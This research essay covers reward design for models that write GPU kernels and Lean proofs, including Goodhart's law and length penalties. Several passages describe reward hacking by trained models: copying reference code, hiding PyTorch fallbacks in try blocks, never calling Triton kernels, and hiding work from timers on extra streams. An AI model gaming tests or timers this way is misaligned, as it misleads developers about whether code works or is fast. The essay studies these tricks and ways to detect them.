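Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens, and a length penalty could trigger any of them.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so the highest scores are partly due to luck. Short programs may be better designed on average, but the very shortest will be less well designed than their length suggests.

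How much this matters depends on how often large errors occur. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. When the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are relatively common, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. An example of a huge error is a false hundredfold speedup recorded because a kernel interfered with the timer.

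In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the measure into a range where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Cutting an ordinary program from 400 lines to 300 may remove repetition, but cutting a 60-character program to 58 usually requires a trick that makes the code very hard to read.

Causal Goodhart happens when someone changes a measure without changing what made it informative. Good design may make programs shorter, but deleting comments shortens a program without improving its design. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example for written answers. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a model that scores answers may learn to reward length, and training another model to score well with it then produces longer answers that are no better.

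Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this category. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Training by reward works much like the bounty. Even if the model has no intention to cheat, updates reinforce whatever raises the measurement the designers chose to reward, including changes to things they assumed would stay fixed.

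### Kernels that earn rewards without doing the work

GPU code provides some of the clearest examples of reward hacking. In early experiments with smaller models, Baronio and colleagues often found programs that copied the PyTorch reference they were supposed to replace. A correct program scores 0.3 plus its speedup over the reference, so a copy scores about 1.3, while a working kernel that runs at half the reference's speed scores 0.8. When a model can't yet write working kernels, a copy may be the only answer in its group with a positive reward, and training then reinforces it strongly.

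Other programs put a broken kernel inside a `try` statement and called PyTorch when it failed, or inherited the reference's code and added nothing. Baronio and colleagues responded by giving zero reward to any program that contained PyTorch's neural-network functions or the words `try`, `except` or `pass`. These rules can have side effects, since a genuine kernel with ordinary error handling would also get zero.

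Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTriton*, measured the effect of such a rule. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write Triton code, first on examples and then by reinforcement learning. The reward was 1 if a program passed its tests and a checker recognised it as Triton, and 0 otherwise. The table counts outputs that lacked `@triton.jit`, the marker every Triton kernel needs.

| Training | TritonBench-T (166 tasks) | KernelBench level 1 (100 tasks) |
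|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 4 | 4 |
| Examples, then a reward for passing tests | 18 | 25 |
| Examples, then a reward for passing tests in Triton | 5 | 6 |

Rewarding only passing tests made the model more likely to avoid Triton, apparently by using ordinary PyTorch, which is easier to get right. This shift to a higher abstraction level was measured against a comparison run, and the reward had no length penalty. The result strengthens the case that CuTe could have become more common in CUDA-L2 for reasons other than length.

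The checker missed some programs that defined a Triton kernel but never called it and did all the computation in PyTorch. In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found reward hacking in about 10% of the released AutoTriton model's programs on KernelBench's level 1. One example in the paper defined a kernel without running it and skipped the real computation in the mode used for timing, which made the program look fast.

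The remedy was to record which Triton kernels actually run and mark a program incorrect if none do. With this check, the share of hacked programs on level 2 fell from about 20% at the start of training to about 3%. Without it, progress stalled after about 50 steps.

A program can pass that check and still be of little use. In one case of what Liu and colleagues call "lazy optimization", the model wrote a kernel for a simple sum and left everything else to PyTorch. The kernel took up 0.014% of the GPU's running time, so making it faster could not have noticeably sped up the program. In a better program, the model's kernels accounted for 86% of the running time. The lazy program is correct and may be slightly faster than the reference, so it isn't clearly reward hacking. The reward was too high for such an easy success. Liu and colleagues added a reward term for the share of running time spent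 in the model's own kernels. Combined with a filter that discarded most lazy samples, it substantially increased the share of programs at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference.

A program can also lower its recorded time without running faster. In CUDA-L1, some programs moved work to additional streams, which are separate queues of GPU operations, while the timer measured only the main stream.

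### Goals that nobody wrote down

Some of these cases are reward hacking on almost any view of what the designers wanted. Whether the others count depends on goals that the reward doesn't include. The table classifies each change assuming the designers want only fast, correct code, then gives a fact that could change the classification.

| Change | Why the reward rises | Verdict | What could alter it |
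|---|---|---|---|
| Using a concise library | Fewer lines | Harmless side effect if speed holds up | The code must run where the library is unavailable |
| One-letter variable names | Fewer characters | Harmless side effect | People have to read the code |
| Removing error handling | Fewer lines, and the tests trigger no errors | Reward hacking if errors occur in use | Other software guarantees valid inputs |
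| Writing a Triton kernel but never calling it | The program passes a check for Triton | Reward hacking | The team only needs a working program |
| Copying the reference | The program passes its tests at normal speed | Reward hacking | The team only needs a working program |
| Moving work to another stream | The timer misses it | Reward hacking | The work overlaps and the total time really falls |

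Whether short variable names do harm depends on how the code is used. If a machine compiles a kernel once and nobody reads the code, they do no harm. If an engineer has to fix a bug in the same kernel a year later, short names make the work harder, and a penalty per character will have rewarded the model for using them.

Portability is harder to judge. Raw CUDA and CuTe both target NVIDIA's GPUs, so switching from one to the other doesn't tie a team to a new manufacturer. But a CuTe kernel depends on a copy of CUTLASS, and a team that later moved to another company's hardware might find plain CUDA easier to convert. The designers may not have had an opinion about this until the question came up.

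Skalse and colleagues conclude from their theorem that if the true reward includes everything people care about, a reward for one narrow task will always be hackable with respect to it. Calling a change harmless therefore means little without specifying which goals were considered.

### Why a scored feature brings others with it

Training also spreads features that nobody scored if they tend to go with a higher reward. The effect is easy to calculate for an idealised update that multiplies each program's probability by 1 + ηA, where A is the program's reward minus the average and η is a small step size. Let F be 1 if a program uses a library and 0 if it doesn't. The share of programs that use the library then changes by

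$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[F]=\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,R)=\eta\,[\mathrm{Cov}(F,s)-\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(F,L)]$$

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together.

Suppose half of a model's kernels are copies of the raw kernel from the earlier example and half are copies of the library kernel. The small difference in speed contributes −0.005 to the covariance between library use and reward, and at β = 0.0001 the difference in length contributes +0.00625. The total is positive, so the library kernel becomes more common, entirely because of the length penalty.

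The effect depends on how strongly library use correlates with short code in the model's own samples. If only 1% of the samples use the library, both contributions shrink to about a twenty-fifth of these values, and if none do, the library can't spread. The effect also stops once every kernel is equally short, because length then no longer favours any library. If the model finds other ways to write short kernels, the correlation weakens and so does the effect. Unscored features should therefore spread most when the model rarely produces the scored feature without them.

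The formula treats each program's probability as separate, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all its answers. A habit that training reinforces on one kind of task can therefore spread to others, including tasks where the reward never applied.

### Long answers and goblins

The best-known example outside programming is the length of chatbot answers. Developers often train chatbots against a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that most of the improvement in reward from this training came from longer answers, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the training's benefits. The answers people preferred had tended to be longer, so training made the chatbot's answers longer.

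As a remedy, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proposed *ODIN*, a reward model with two outputs. They train one to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, then use only the second for reinforcement learning. A similar approach might work for kernels if developers wanted a conciseness score that didn't depend on the choice of library, but they would first have to know which correlation to remove.

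OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could choose, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses.

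The company then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets the company checked, the reward that encouraged the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with those words higher. The designers had wanted playful language, and the model's playful samples often mentioned goblins.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that prompt. Some of the model's own answers also went into later training data, which probably reinforced the habit. OpenAI did not publish a repeat of the training without the reward, so its evidence is weaker than an ablation. But it compared scores on matched tasks and tracked the habit during training, and no one has published nearly as much about CUDA-L2's use of CuTe. Su and colleagues could run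 the same audit on stored samples. They would compare the rewards of kernels with and without CuTe for the same matrix sizes, then check how much of any difference came from length.

### Whether a harmless side effect matters

One view is that developers should judge a model by its results. If the kernels are correct and fast, it matters little whether the model chose CuTe for its speed, its brevity or its prominence in the training data. Human programmers also pick libraries for mixed reasons. Every reward influences thousands of features that nobody measures, more than any team could investigate. Some side effects are welcome. OpenAI writes that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. Similarly, a library that handles index arithmetic may prevent mistakes.

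Good results are evidence only about the conditions that someone tested. A library that works well on one generation of GPUs may be a poor choice on the next, and a model that learned to prefer it for its brevity might keep choosing it. More training can also turn a good result into a bad one. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true reward at first rose along with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Side effects can outlast their cause. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the source of its models' habit of mentioning goblins, and GPT-5.5 mentioned them even more often than GPT-5.4 had.

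On this second view, an unmeasured influence on a program's design is a risk even when today's programs are good. If many developers use the same model and it favors one library, a flaw in that library could affect a great deal of software at once.

Side effects are easier to detect in a model's choice of libraries than in most other features, because a program has to name the libraries it uses. Counting the `#include` lines in each batch of samples would take very little effort and would show a drift towards CuTe during training. This partly answers the usual objection that concern about side effects applies to every reward and so gives developers no guidance about where to look. A change in design is much harder to notice when it has no name to search for, such as a growing habit of dividing every problem into tiles in the same way. Attempts to remove a side effect can also do damage. For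 example, a ban on `try` and `except` could teach a model to leave out useful error handling.

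## Whether shorter or higher-level code runs faster

If a team wants fast kernels, a shift towards CuTe does no harm as long as the kernels stay fast. Two easily confused claims suggest that they will: shorter programs run faster, and models write faster programs with higher-level tools. Neither claim implies the other, because code can be short without being high-level, as golfed programs are.

### When instruction count tracks running time

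A rough model of the running time of one thread is

$$T\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_i\,c_i$$

Here N is the length of the compiled program in instructions, n_i is how many times instruction i runs, and c_i is the number of clock cycles it adds each time. Running time is roughly proportional to length when every instruction runs once and all take about the same time. This is roughly true of code that has no jumps (straight-line code) and works mostly on data already in registers.

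Loops change n_i. Suppose a loop adds up 1,024 numbers and needs four instructions per pass: load a number, add it, advance the position, and jump back if any numbers are left. The processor executes 4,096 instructions. Compilers often unroll such loops so that each pass handles several numbers. With four numbers per pass, the loop grows to ten instructions but makes only 256 passes, so the processor executes 2,560 instructions. Too much unrolling can slow a program down, for example when the code no longer fits in the processor's instruction cache.

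Inlining has a similar effect. The compiler copies a function's body into each place that calls it, which removes the call overhead and lets the compiler simplify each copy separately. The compiled program then contains the body n times again, which reverses the saving in the break-even formula.

The number of cycles an operation takes, c_i, depends on memory access. On a GPU, an addition takes a few cycles and a fetch from global memory takes hundreds. Tiling makes matrix multiplication faster by reducing these fetches, even though it needs far more code. GPUs also run other warps while one waits for memory, so adding up a single thread's cycles predicts a program's speed poorly.

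### Superoptimizers and AlphaDev

Programmers have searched for the shortest possible machine code since at least 1987, when Massalin's *Superoptimizer* described a program that tries every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, until one gives the same results as the original code. One of its targets was the signum function, which returns 1 for positive numbers, −1 for negative numbers and 0 for zero. A C compiler produced nine instructions for it on Motorola's 68020 processor, and a clever programmer could write it in six. The superoptimizer found a four-instruction version with no jumps. This version doubles the number, which moves the sign into the processor's carry flag, then builds the answer by adding and subtracting that flag.

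Massalin's superoptimizer was practical only for programs of up to about a dozen instructions. Massalin guaranteed that its results were as small as possible, but not as fast as possible. The usual method for computing an absolute value has three instructions, one of them a jump. When Massalin excluded jumps, the smallest program the superoptimizer found had five, and Massalin noted that this longer version might be faster on processors where jumps are slow.

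DeepMind's AlphaDev used reinforcement learning for the same kind of search. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023), the agent writes a sorting routine one assembly instruction at a time and earns rewards for correctness and speed. For routines that sort exactly three, four or five numbers, the researchers rewarded speed by penalising length, because these routines have no branches and their length correlates closely with their running time. Routines that accept up to three, four or five numbers ("VarSort" in the table) have to branch. A length penalty still produced much shorter programs, but length no longer reliably predicted speed, so the researchers also trained AlphaDev on measured running times.

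| Routine | Instructions, AlphaDev | Instructions, human benchmark | Reduction in running time when AlphaDev optimised it directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort 3 | 17 | 18 | – |
| Sort 4 | 28 | 28 | – |
| Sort 5 | 42 | 46 | – |
| VarSort3 | 21 | 33 | 3.9% |
| VarSort4 | 37 | 66 | 5.3% |
| VarSort5 | 63 | 115 | 5.8% |

The lengths and times for the VarSort routines come from separate training runs, so the 63-instruction program may not be the one that was 5.8% faster. AlphaDev also optimised a routine that decodes compressed integers, cutting it from 31 instructions to 27 and making it about three times as fast. A 13% cut in length can't account for a threefold speedup, so most of the gain seems to come from avoiding branches.

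Measuring time took more effort than counting instructions. Mankowitz and colleagues ran each program they timed on 10,000 random inputs, using ten machines during training and 100 for the final results. They took the fifth percentile of the measurements because they assumed that most disturbances only make a program slower. To reduce the amount of timing, they used a neural network to predict running times and timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs the system generated.

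The team also tried a random search that was too slow to use measured times, so it minimised length and timed the correct programs only at the end. When it started from a nearly optimal program, this search matched AlphaDev on the routines without branches, but its VarSort routines were slower. The two systems differed in search method as well as target, so the speed gap cannot be attributed solely to minimising length.

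The shortest program was not always the best choice, even without branches. When the team translated its routines back into C++ for the C++ standard library, it used a 43-instruction version of Sort 5 instead of the 42-instruction one because the longer version gave more efficient C++ code.

### Short source code and long machine code

AlphaDev and the superoptimizer both counted machine instructions. A penalty on source code is a step further from running time, because the compiler can expand or shrink what the programmer wrote. This CUDA fragment adds up 64 floating-point numbers:

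```cpp
#pragma unroll
for (int i = 0; i < 64; ++i) s += x[i];
```

The first line is a directive to unroll the loop completely, so the machine code contains 64 additions. Changing it to `#pragma unroll 1` keeps the loop. This makes the source two characters longer but the machine code much shorter, with one addition that runs 64 times. The unrolled version will often be faster despite its longer machine code.

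Very similar source code can also compile to different instructions. Kernels in ThunderKittens, a CUDA C++ library of tile operations, often need a single thread to start a memory copy. Programmers used to select that thread with the condition `warp::laneid() == 0`. Sul and Ré found in *ThunderKittens 2.0* that NVIDIA's assembler could not tell that only one thread would reach the copy, so it added a loop to handle up to 32 threads in turn. Writing `warp::elect_leader()` instead removes the loop. The new condition is one character longer but two language tokens shorter. Making this kind of change throughout their kernels raised the speed of small matrix multiplications by up to 10%.

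### Fewer lines at cuBLAS speed

Short, high-level code can be very fast when experts write the library it uses. Sul and Ré say that the new version of ThunderKittens let them write faster kernels in fewer lines. The library's matrix multiplications match or beat cuBLAS on NVIDIA's B200 GPU with 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers.

Much of this speed came from studying the hardware instructions underneath the library. For example, the library's multiplication function contained two memory fences, instructions that make sure earlier writes are visible before the next step begins. Together they reduced throughput by 20 to 30 trillion operations per second. Sul and Ré worked through NVIDIA's documentation, concluded that neither fence was necessary in this case, and removed both. Their 4-bit kernels were also about 10% too slow for weeks because, due to a typo in the documentation, they didn't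 know that two instructions could safely run one after the other without an explicit wait.

Removing a fence makes the code shorter and faster. But if the fence was necessary, the program has a race condition, an error that depends on timing and may not show up in a handful of tests. A length penalty rewards removing a necessary fence as much as removing an unnecessary one, and the speed reward may too. Putting fences inside a well-tested library function reduces this risk, because the model doesn't have to decide where they go. Later improvements to the function also speed up every kernel that calls it, without changing the kernel's length.

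### CuTe and raw CUDA with the same model

Models may not use a library as well as its developers do. *CuTeGen* (Saba, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant test for CUDA-L2. It compares CudaForge, an earlier agent that writes raw CUDA, with a new agent that writes kernels in CuTe and repeatedly tests and revises them, without training the underlying model. Both agents used GPT-5 and an RTX 4090 on 209 tasks from the Stanford benchmark.

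| | CuTeGen | CudaForge |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed relative to PyTorch | 1.71 | 0.89 |
| Tasks with a correct kernel | 87% | 63% |
| Tasks with a kernel faster than PyTorch | 36% | 22% |
| Cost per task | $1.69 | $1.41 |

The averages depend heavily on a few tasks. CuTeGen's kernel for multiplying by a diagonal matrix was 16 times as fast as PyTorch, and CudaForge's was 10 times as fast. The agents also differ in ways other than their library. CuTeGen's prompts include a detailed debugging guide and an instruction to preserve numerical precision. CudaForge lowered the precision in about a quarter of cases, and Saba and colleagues excluded the speedups from those cases. For complex kernels, CuTeGen also withholds profiler measurements from the model until the kernel's structure has settled, because early measurements tended to make the model adjust small settings too soon.

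An ablation on the single-operation tasks comes closer to isolating the library. Here the researchers changed one part of CuTeGen at a time:

| Version | All tasks | Matrix multiplication | Activation functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1.35 | 1.62 | 1.82 |
| Raw CUDA instead of CuTe | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.79 |
| Profiler measurements from the start | 1.34 | 1.18 | 1.80 |
| No profiler measurements | 1.23 | 1.47 | 1.76 |

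CuTe made a large difference in matrix multiplication and almost none for activation functions, which process each number separately and don't need complicated tiling. This is the best available evidence that CuTe helps a model write faster matrix multiplications, as Su and colleagues believe it did in CUDA-L2. But the raw CUDA version also lost all the prompting about CuTe, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the library. For matrix multiplication, the stage at which profiler measurements were introduced mattered even more than CuTe. It seemed to make no difference over all tasks, because one unusually fast kernel raised the average of the version that had the measurements from the start.

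The result may not apply to CUDA-L2's setting. On most matrix shapes neither agent beat PyTorch, and CUDA-L2's gains nearly disappeared on the largest matrices. Speed relative to PyTorch also depends on the GPU. In *KernelBenchX* (2026), 18% of correct model-written kernels ran slower than PyTorch on the A100, which CUDA-L2 used, compared with 76% on the L20.

### Triton and CUDA with the same model

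Comparisons between Triton and CUDA are more common, but their results conflict. For AutoTriton, Li and colleagues gave two general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, ten attempts at each benchmark task in each language. On single operations (level 1) and short sequences of operations (level 2), both models wrote correct kernels less often in Triton than in CUDA, and their Triton kernels were slower. On level 1, Claude Sonnet 4's median speed relative to PyTorch was 0.97 in CUDA and 0.76 in Triton, and DeepSeek-R1's was 0.85 in CUDA and 0.62 in Triton.

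A later paper, *KernelZero* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), suggests the opposite. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with the same method, one to write CUDA and one to write Triton. They also tested several models without this training, counting how often a single attempt was correct. The table combines their results with the ten-attempt results for Claude and DeepSeek.

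| Model | Attempts | Level 1: CUDA | Level 1: Triton | Level 2: CUDA | Level 2: Triton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 64% | 57% | 92% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 10 | 97% | 74% | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1 | 35.1% | 55.7% | 28.0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1 | 16.7% | 20.3% | 1.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| The same 7B model after training | 1 | 75.8% | 77.2% | 69.6% | 72.5% |

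After training, the two copies were about equally accurate, but the Triton programs were fast much more often. On level 1, a single attempt was correct and faster than PyTorch 43.9% of the time in Triton and 17.6% in CUDA. On level 2, the figures were 65.4% in Triton and 2.4% in CUDA.

Ke and colleagues give two reasons for the gap in speed. The first is that Triton makes it easier to express common tiling patterns and to merge several operations into one kernel. The second is that the CUDA programs didn't call NVIDIA's libraries but the PyTorch reference did, so the programs' own code for matrix multiplication and convolution was compared with the libraries' code. If the Triton programs left convolutions to PyTorch, as AutoTriton's often did, they had an easier task. The Triton copy also started with more training examples, about 60,000 against 42,000, because the model that wrote the examples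 was correct more often in Triton.

A penalty on the length of whole answers could push a model towards different languages on different tasks, rather than always towards the higher-level one. In the same study, the trained model's answers, including the reasoning before the code, averaged 3,800 tokens in Triton and 2,800 in CUDA on level 1, but 3,700 in Triton and 4,500 in CUDA on level 2.

Some of the disagreement comes from code that has nothing to do with the GPU. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) varied only the language, keeping the model, hardware and prompts fixed. None of the CUDA kernels were correct, compared with 10.7% in Triton (six of 56 tasks). But 80% of the CUDA failures were compilation errors in the surrounding C++ code, such as the code that connects a kernel to Python, so most attempts failed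 before the kernel could run. In Triton, the model's mistakes were mostly in the kernel itself. A benchmark that supplied the connecting code might give a very different result.

*MetaKernelBench* (2026) has a cleaner design. It pairs tasks that differ only in language, either CuTe's Python version or another kernel language called TIRx, and forbids importing library kernels in either. However, both languages give the programmer explicit control over memory and synchronisation, so the pairs compare two similar levels of abstraction instead of a high and a low one.

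### Why a library can help or hurt a model

A shorter program is more likely to be correct only if the model is familiar enough with the tools that make it short. Suppose a kernel requires N decisions and the model gets each one right independently with probability q. The whole kernel is then correct with probability q^N. With q = 0.99, a raw kernel that needs 120 decisions is correct 30% of the time, and a library version that needs only 40 is correct 67% of the time. But if the model is less familiar with the library and q falls to 0.97, the library version is also correct only 30% of the time.

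The results for the untrained models are consistent with this. The smallest Qwen model almost never wrote a correct Triton kernel on level 1, while GPT-oss-120B did better in Triton than in CUDA. The obstacle may be disappearing as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 wrote correct Triton kernels for 91.1% of their tasks, with no compilation failures, but they don't report its CUDA results.

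A library also narrows the search for a fast kernel. If its building blocks already handle tiling well, more of the programs a model tries will be reasonably fast. But a library can still leave too many choices. CUTLASS has hundreds of template parameters, which models struggle to set correctly and consistently, according to *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026). The paper's solution is a small language on top of CUTLASS that exposes only the settings that matter for speed.

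Narrowing the search can also exclude the fastest programs. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) describes CuTe's Python version as a lower-level language than Triton that can reach higher performance because it exposes more of the hardware. *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs* (2026) cites earlier work in which Triton kernels were typically 5 to 15% slower than hand-optimised CUTLASS on tasks limited by memory speed. A correct high-level program can also be extremely slow with no obvious sign of it in the source. Agarwal and colleagues mention a kernel in TileLang, another tile-based language, that passed the benchmark's correctness check but ran 300 times slower than PyTorch.

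The best level of abstraction for a GPU kernel depends on what limits its speed. The agent in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) uses Triton where quick specialisation matters, CUDA C++ where it needs direct control over shared memory and low-level instructions, and CuTe or CUTLASS where it needs explicit layouts for the tensor cores. It chooses among them using profiler measurements and the constraints of each task. A fixed reward per line saved is the same whatever limits the kernel's speed.

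### Rewarding structure directly

A team that wants faster kernels can reward measured speed instead of length, but how it turns the measurements into a reward still matters. In an ablation, *CUDA Agent* replaced fixed rewards for reaching speed milestones with the raw speed ratio. The resulting programs were correct about as often but considerably slower, which agrees with Chambon and colleagues' finding that coarse speed rewards work better than fine-grained ones.

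Even an accurate timing doesn't show which part of a program made it fast, so CudaPerf, the system in *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation*, adds a reward for structure. It extracts eleven features from the code, including the number of threads per block, the number of synchronisation points, and whether neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses, which lets the GPU combine their memory accesses. A small neural network turns the features into a score. The researchers trained it beforehand on pairs of programs for the same task, one from the fastest quarter and one from the slowest quarter, so the weight of each feature comes from measured speeds.

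They then trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with each reward alone and with both together. These are the results on the Stanford benchmark, with five attempts per task:

| Reward during training | Correct | Average speed relative to PyTorch |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and speed | 84% | 4.3 |
| Structure only | 76% | 3.7 |
| Both | 93% | 6.41 |

Before training, the model got 56% of the tasks right and its average speed was 0.53. The three versions ranked in the same order on two sets of C programs that the model translated into CUDA. This comparison of versions is the kind of ablation that CUDA-L2's length penalty lacks, though it doesn't show which of the eleven features helped.

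The structural score is still a proxy and could have side effects of its own. Blocks of 128 to 256 threads score highest for block size, even in kernels where another size would be faster. The feature extractor also looks for array accesses and works out how each index depends on `threadIdx.x`, the thread's number. A CuTe kernel leaves most of that arithmetic to the library, so the extractor would probably find few accesses to score, however efficient the kernel was. If the missing features lowered the total score, the reward would push a model away from CuTe and towards raw CUDA, the opposite of the effect that Su and colleagues attribute to their length penalty. Taking the same features from the compiled code or a profiler would avoid this, because both show the GPU's memory accesses whichever library the source code uses.

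## What experiments with rewards for brevity have found

Researchers have tested rewards for brevity on other kinds of code, sometimes with the comparison run that CUDA-L2 lacks. The closest parallel is in formal mathematics, where a proof is a kind of program and a model can shorten it by calling a more powerful routine.

### A model trained to shorten proofs

Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer checks. Most Lean proofs are sequences of tactics, commands that each carry out part of the argument. Some tactics apply one named theorem, while others search for an argument automatically. For example, `omega` tries to prove statements about whole numbers that involve only sums, multiples and comparisons.

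Models that learn only from whether their proofs check can write very long ones. The Seed-Prover system solved one problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad in 4,357 lines of Lean, with 16 times as many characters as the informal version of the proof. In *ProofOptimizer*, Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shorten such proofs. They measured length in Lean's own tokens and ignored comments, line breaks and the length of names, which ruled out the simplest code-golf tricks.

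They began with expert iteration. In each round, the model wrote four shorter versions of every proof in a collection of 145,000, and Lean discarded the versions that didn't check. The model then trained on the shortest valid version of each proof, provided it was at least 20% shorter than the original. After two rounds, the researchers also tried reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$R(x,y)=\frac{|x|-|y|}{|x|}$$

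Here x is the original proof, y is the new one, and the bars stand for length. Cutting a proof from 200 tokens to 50 gives a reward of 0.75. The reward is 0 if the new proof is invalid or longer than the original. The paper prints the numerator as |y| − |x|, which would make the reward negative for every shorter proof. This is evidently a sign error, because the paper describes the reward as the relative shortening.

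Unlike CUDA-L2's reward, this one favours only brevity, and only in valid proofs. The model can't gain by leaving out a step that the theorem needs, because Lean checks the whole proof, whereas a kernel's tests cover only some inputs. An invalid attempt gets the same reward as leaving the proof unchanged, which encourages risky rewrites. If an attempt to cut 80% of a proof has a 50% chance of being valid, its average reward is 0.4, the same as for a 40% cut that is certain to be valid.

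The researchers tested the model on proofs of competition problems from two benchmarks. The 194 proofs from miniF2F averaged 334 tokens, and the 75 from the harder PutnamBench averaged 1,468. The table shows the average reduction in length from one attempt and from the best of 32, after a simple tool had removed tactics that did nothing.

| Training | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
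|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for shortening | 17.6% | 56.2% | 3.9% | 20.5% |
| Two rounds of expert iteration | 45.1% | 70.6% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Three rounds of expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved single attempts, but the best of 32 attempts was worse than after a third round of expert iteration. Gu and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity, since extra attempts add less when they are more alike. The effect is clearest on PutnamBench, where the best of 32 was worse than before reinforcement learning. A team that generates many kernels and keeps only the best could lose more from the reduced diversity than it gains from a better average.

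Running the model repeatedly on its own shortest valid output shortened proofs much further. After eight rounds with the expert-iteration model, the average miniF2F proof had shrunk from 334 tokens to 75, and the average PutnamBench proof from 1,468 to 811.

The short proofs were also slightly better training data. Gu and colleagues trained one copy of a model on original proofs, which averaged 147 tokens, and another on shortened proofs of the same theorems, which averaged 85. The copy trained on short proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F, a result they call preliminary.

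### Short proofs and powerful tactics

A powerful tactic in Lean works much like a high-level library, because its code doesn't count towards the length of the proof. Gu and colleagues report that many miniF2F proofs shrank from a series of explicit steps to a single one, typically a call to an automated tactic such as `linarith`, which handles linear inequalities. In one case the original proof listed all 448 integers from −448 to −1 and ruled out each one, while the shortened version just calls `omega`. The model that wrote the original didn't produce the shorter proof in 64 attempts.

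This is the best evidence that a reward for brevity can favour higher-level tools, but it consists of examples rather than a count of tactics before and after training. Many of the long proofs already used automation. In another example, the shortened proof uses the same `nlinarith` tactic as the original, with fewer hints. Gu and colleagues also list "unnecessarily strong automation" as a fault of machine-written proofs, but their reward does not discourage it.

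A designer can rule out some of these substitutions. LeanPolish (Bourigault, 2026) shortens proofs by searching through possible edits instead of training on a reward. At each step that completes part of a proof, it tries a fixed menu of 15 tactics, skipping any that wouldn't make the proof shorter. A filter then blocks edits that replace a specialised procedure with a more general one. It also protects steps in which the proof's author named a particular theorem, unless the edit replaces a whole block of steps. The filter's only purpose is to keep proofs maintainable, since Lean would accept the blocked edits too.

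Even with this filter, LeanPolish removed 19.7% of the tokens from a set of miniF2F proofs in one pass and 27.5% when it ran until nothing changed. These figures aren't comparable with those for ProofOptimizer, because the proofs and the averaging differ. Bourigault then trained language models on the tool's edits, which followed the filter's rules, but some of the models' own edits broke them.

The tool's edits also show that a new abstraction rarely saves space within a single proof. Of about 33,000 edits, 51.6% deleted unnecessary material and 47.6% substituted a different tactic. Only 0.8% merged near-duplicate facts into a shared one, and these merges had no demonstrable effect on total length. The break-even formula predicts this pattern, since an existing tactic needs no new definition, while a new shared fact adds its own statement and proof.

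When Bourigault combined the search with language models that proposed further edits, an untrained model often did as well as a trained one. Training helped most when models rewrote whole proofs. It raised the reduction from 2.8% to 5.5% there, though the test covered only 19 PutnamBench proofs. Bourigault also cites ImProver 2, by Ahuja and colleagues (2026), another 7-billion-parameter model that learns to rewrite whole proofs. Its training uses expert iteration, followed by preferences between better and worse rewrites.

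### Whether shorter proofs check faster

Lean checked most of ProofOptimizer's shortened proofs faster than the originals. Among the miniF2F proofs, 114 of 194 became more than 10% faster, and 56 of those became more than 50% faster. But how much a proof shrank was only loosely related to how much faster it became. Two of Seed-Prover's Olympiad proofs lost 44% and 52% of their tokens but became only 2% faster, while another lost 54% and became 81% faster.

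Some proofs became much slower to check when shortened. One problem is to find the sum of every second term among 98 terms of a sequence, given the sum of all 98. The original proof derives general formulas for these sums, and Lean checks it in 0.9 seconds. In the short version, Lean writes out all the terms and solves the resulting equations, which takes 10.8 seconds.

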